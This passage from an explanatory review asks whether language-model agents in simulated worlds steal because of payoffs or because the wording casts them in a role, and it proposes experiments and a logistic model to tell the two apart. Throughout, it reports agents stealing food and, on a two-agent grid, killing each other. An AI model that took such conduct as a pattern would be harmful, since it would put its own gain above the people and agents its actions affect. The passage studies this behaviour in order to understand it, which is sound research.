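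Even so, the first reading explains more of the evidence from repeated play. The role of a cooperative neighbour would not by itself predict that Claude would stop saving apples but keep cleaning the river. The second reading better explains how agents act when they face a situation for the first time, as in the two-agent test. Both could be right, since the wording could set an agent's first move and the results could shape later ones. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a survey, takes a similar view, treating behaviour as a product of the model, its surroundings and the feedback it gets.

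### Changing the loot but not the words

The readings make different predictions if researchers vary how much a theft brings in and keep the wording the same. The island agent, for example, can farm for 2 units of food or steal with a 60 per cent chance of success and a penalty of 2 if it fails. Theft yields more than farming on average once the haul exceeds about 4.7 units.

| Change | If incentives explain theft | If the agent plays a role |
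|---|---|---|
| The haul rises from 2 units to 10, same wording | theft becomes much more common, mainly above 4.7 units | little change |
| The harvest doubles, same wording | theft falls | little change |
| A sentence about a game, same payoffs | little change | a large change |

A simple model can measure both influences at once. If $p$ is the chance that an agent steals, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,(\text{average gain from theft} - \text{gain from work})$$

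Here $a$ stands for the habits of a particular model under a particular prompt, and $b$ for its response to payoffs. If models respond to incentives but start from different habits, $a$ will differ between models and $b$ will be clearly positive for all of them. If agents are playing roles, $b$ will be close to zero and $a$ will change sharply when the prompt is reworded. Hungry agents need a separate test, because an agent below a desperation threshold may have good reason to steal at a loss.

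A value of $b$ near zero could also mean that the model cannot do the arithmetic. Researchers could check this by asking it which option yields more. The size of the haul might also suggest a role to the model, since taking ten units from a neighbour's hut may look like greed and taking one may look like need. It would help to run a version in which agents learn the size of the haul by stealing, much as Guo and colleagues' agents learned the value of apples by eating them.

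None of the experiments above included this test. Guo and colleagues changed how much an agent gained from restraint by changing its neighbours, but their agents could not steal. Mohammadi and Yavari varied how much power agents had, but a visit to the forbidden grid always brought 10 units. Wang and colleagues varied the punishment for theft by rewriting its description, so the payoff and the wording changed together. GovSim allows the reverse test because it keeps the arithmetic the same while changing the story, which can be about a lake, a pasture or a river shared by factories.

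Theory cannot settle the question either. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a proof that the right rewards can make universal cooperation an equilibrium in a public goods game. But an equilibrium predicts behaviour only if the players respond to payoffs, and whether language-model agents do is in dispute.

A small world would suit the test better than a simulated town. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* warns that causes become harder to identify as a simulated society grows more complex. Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent grid would be enough if experimenters added food and varied how much of a victim's energy the killer keeps. They could also train agents by reinforcement learning on the same grid and see whether language-model agents and trained agents start killing at the same amount.
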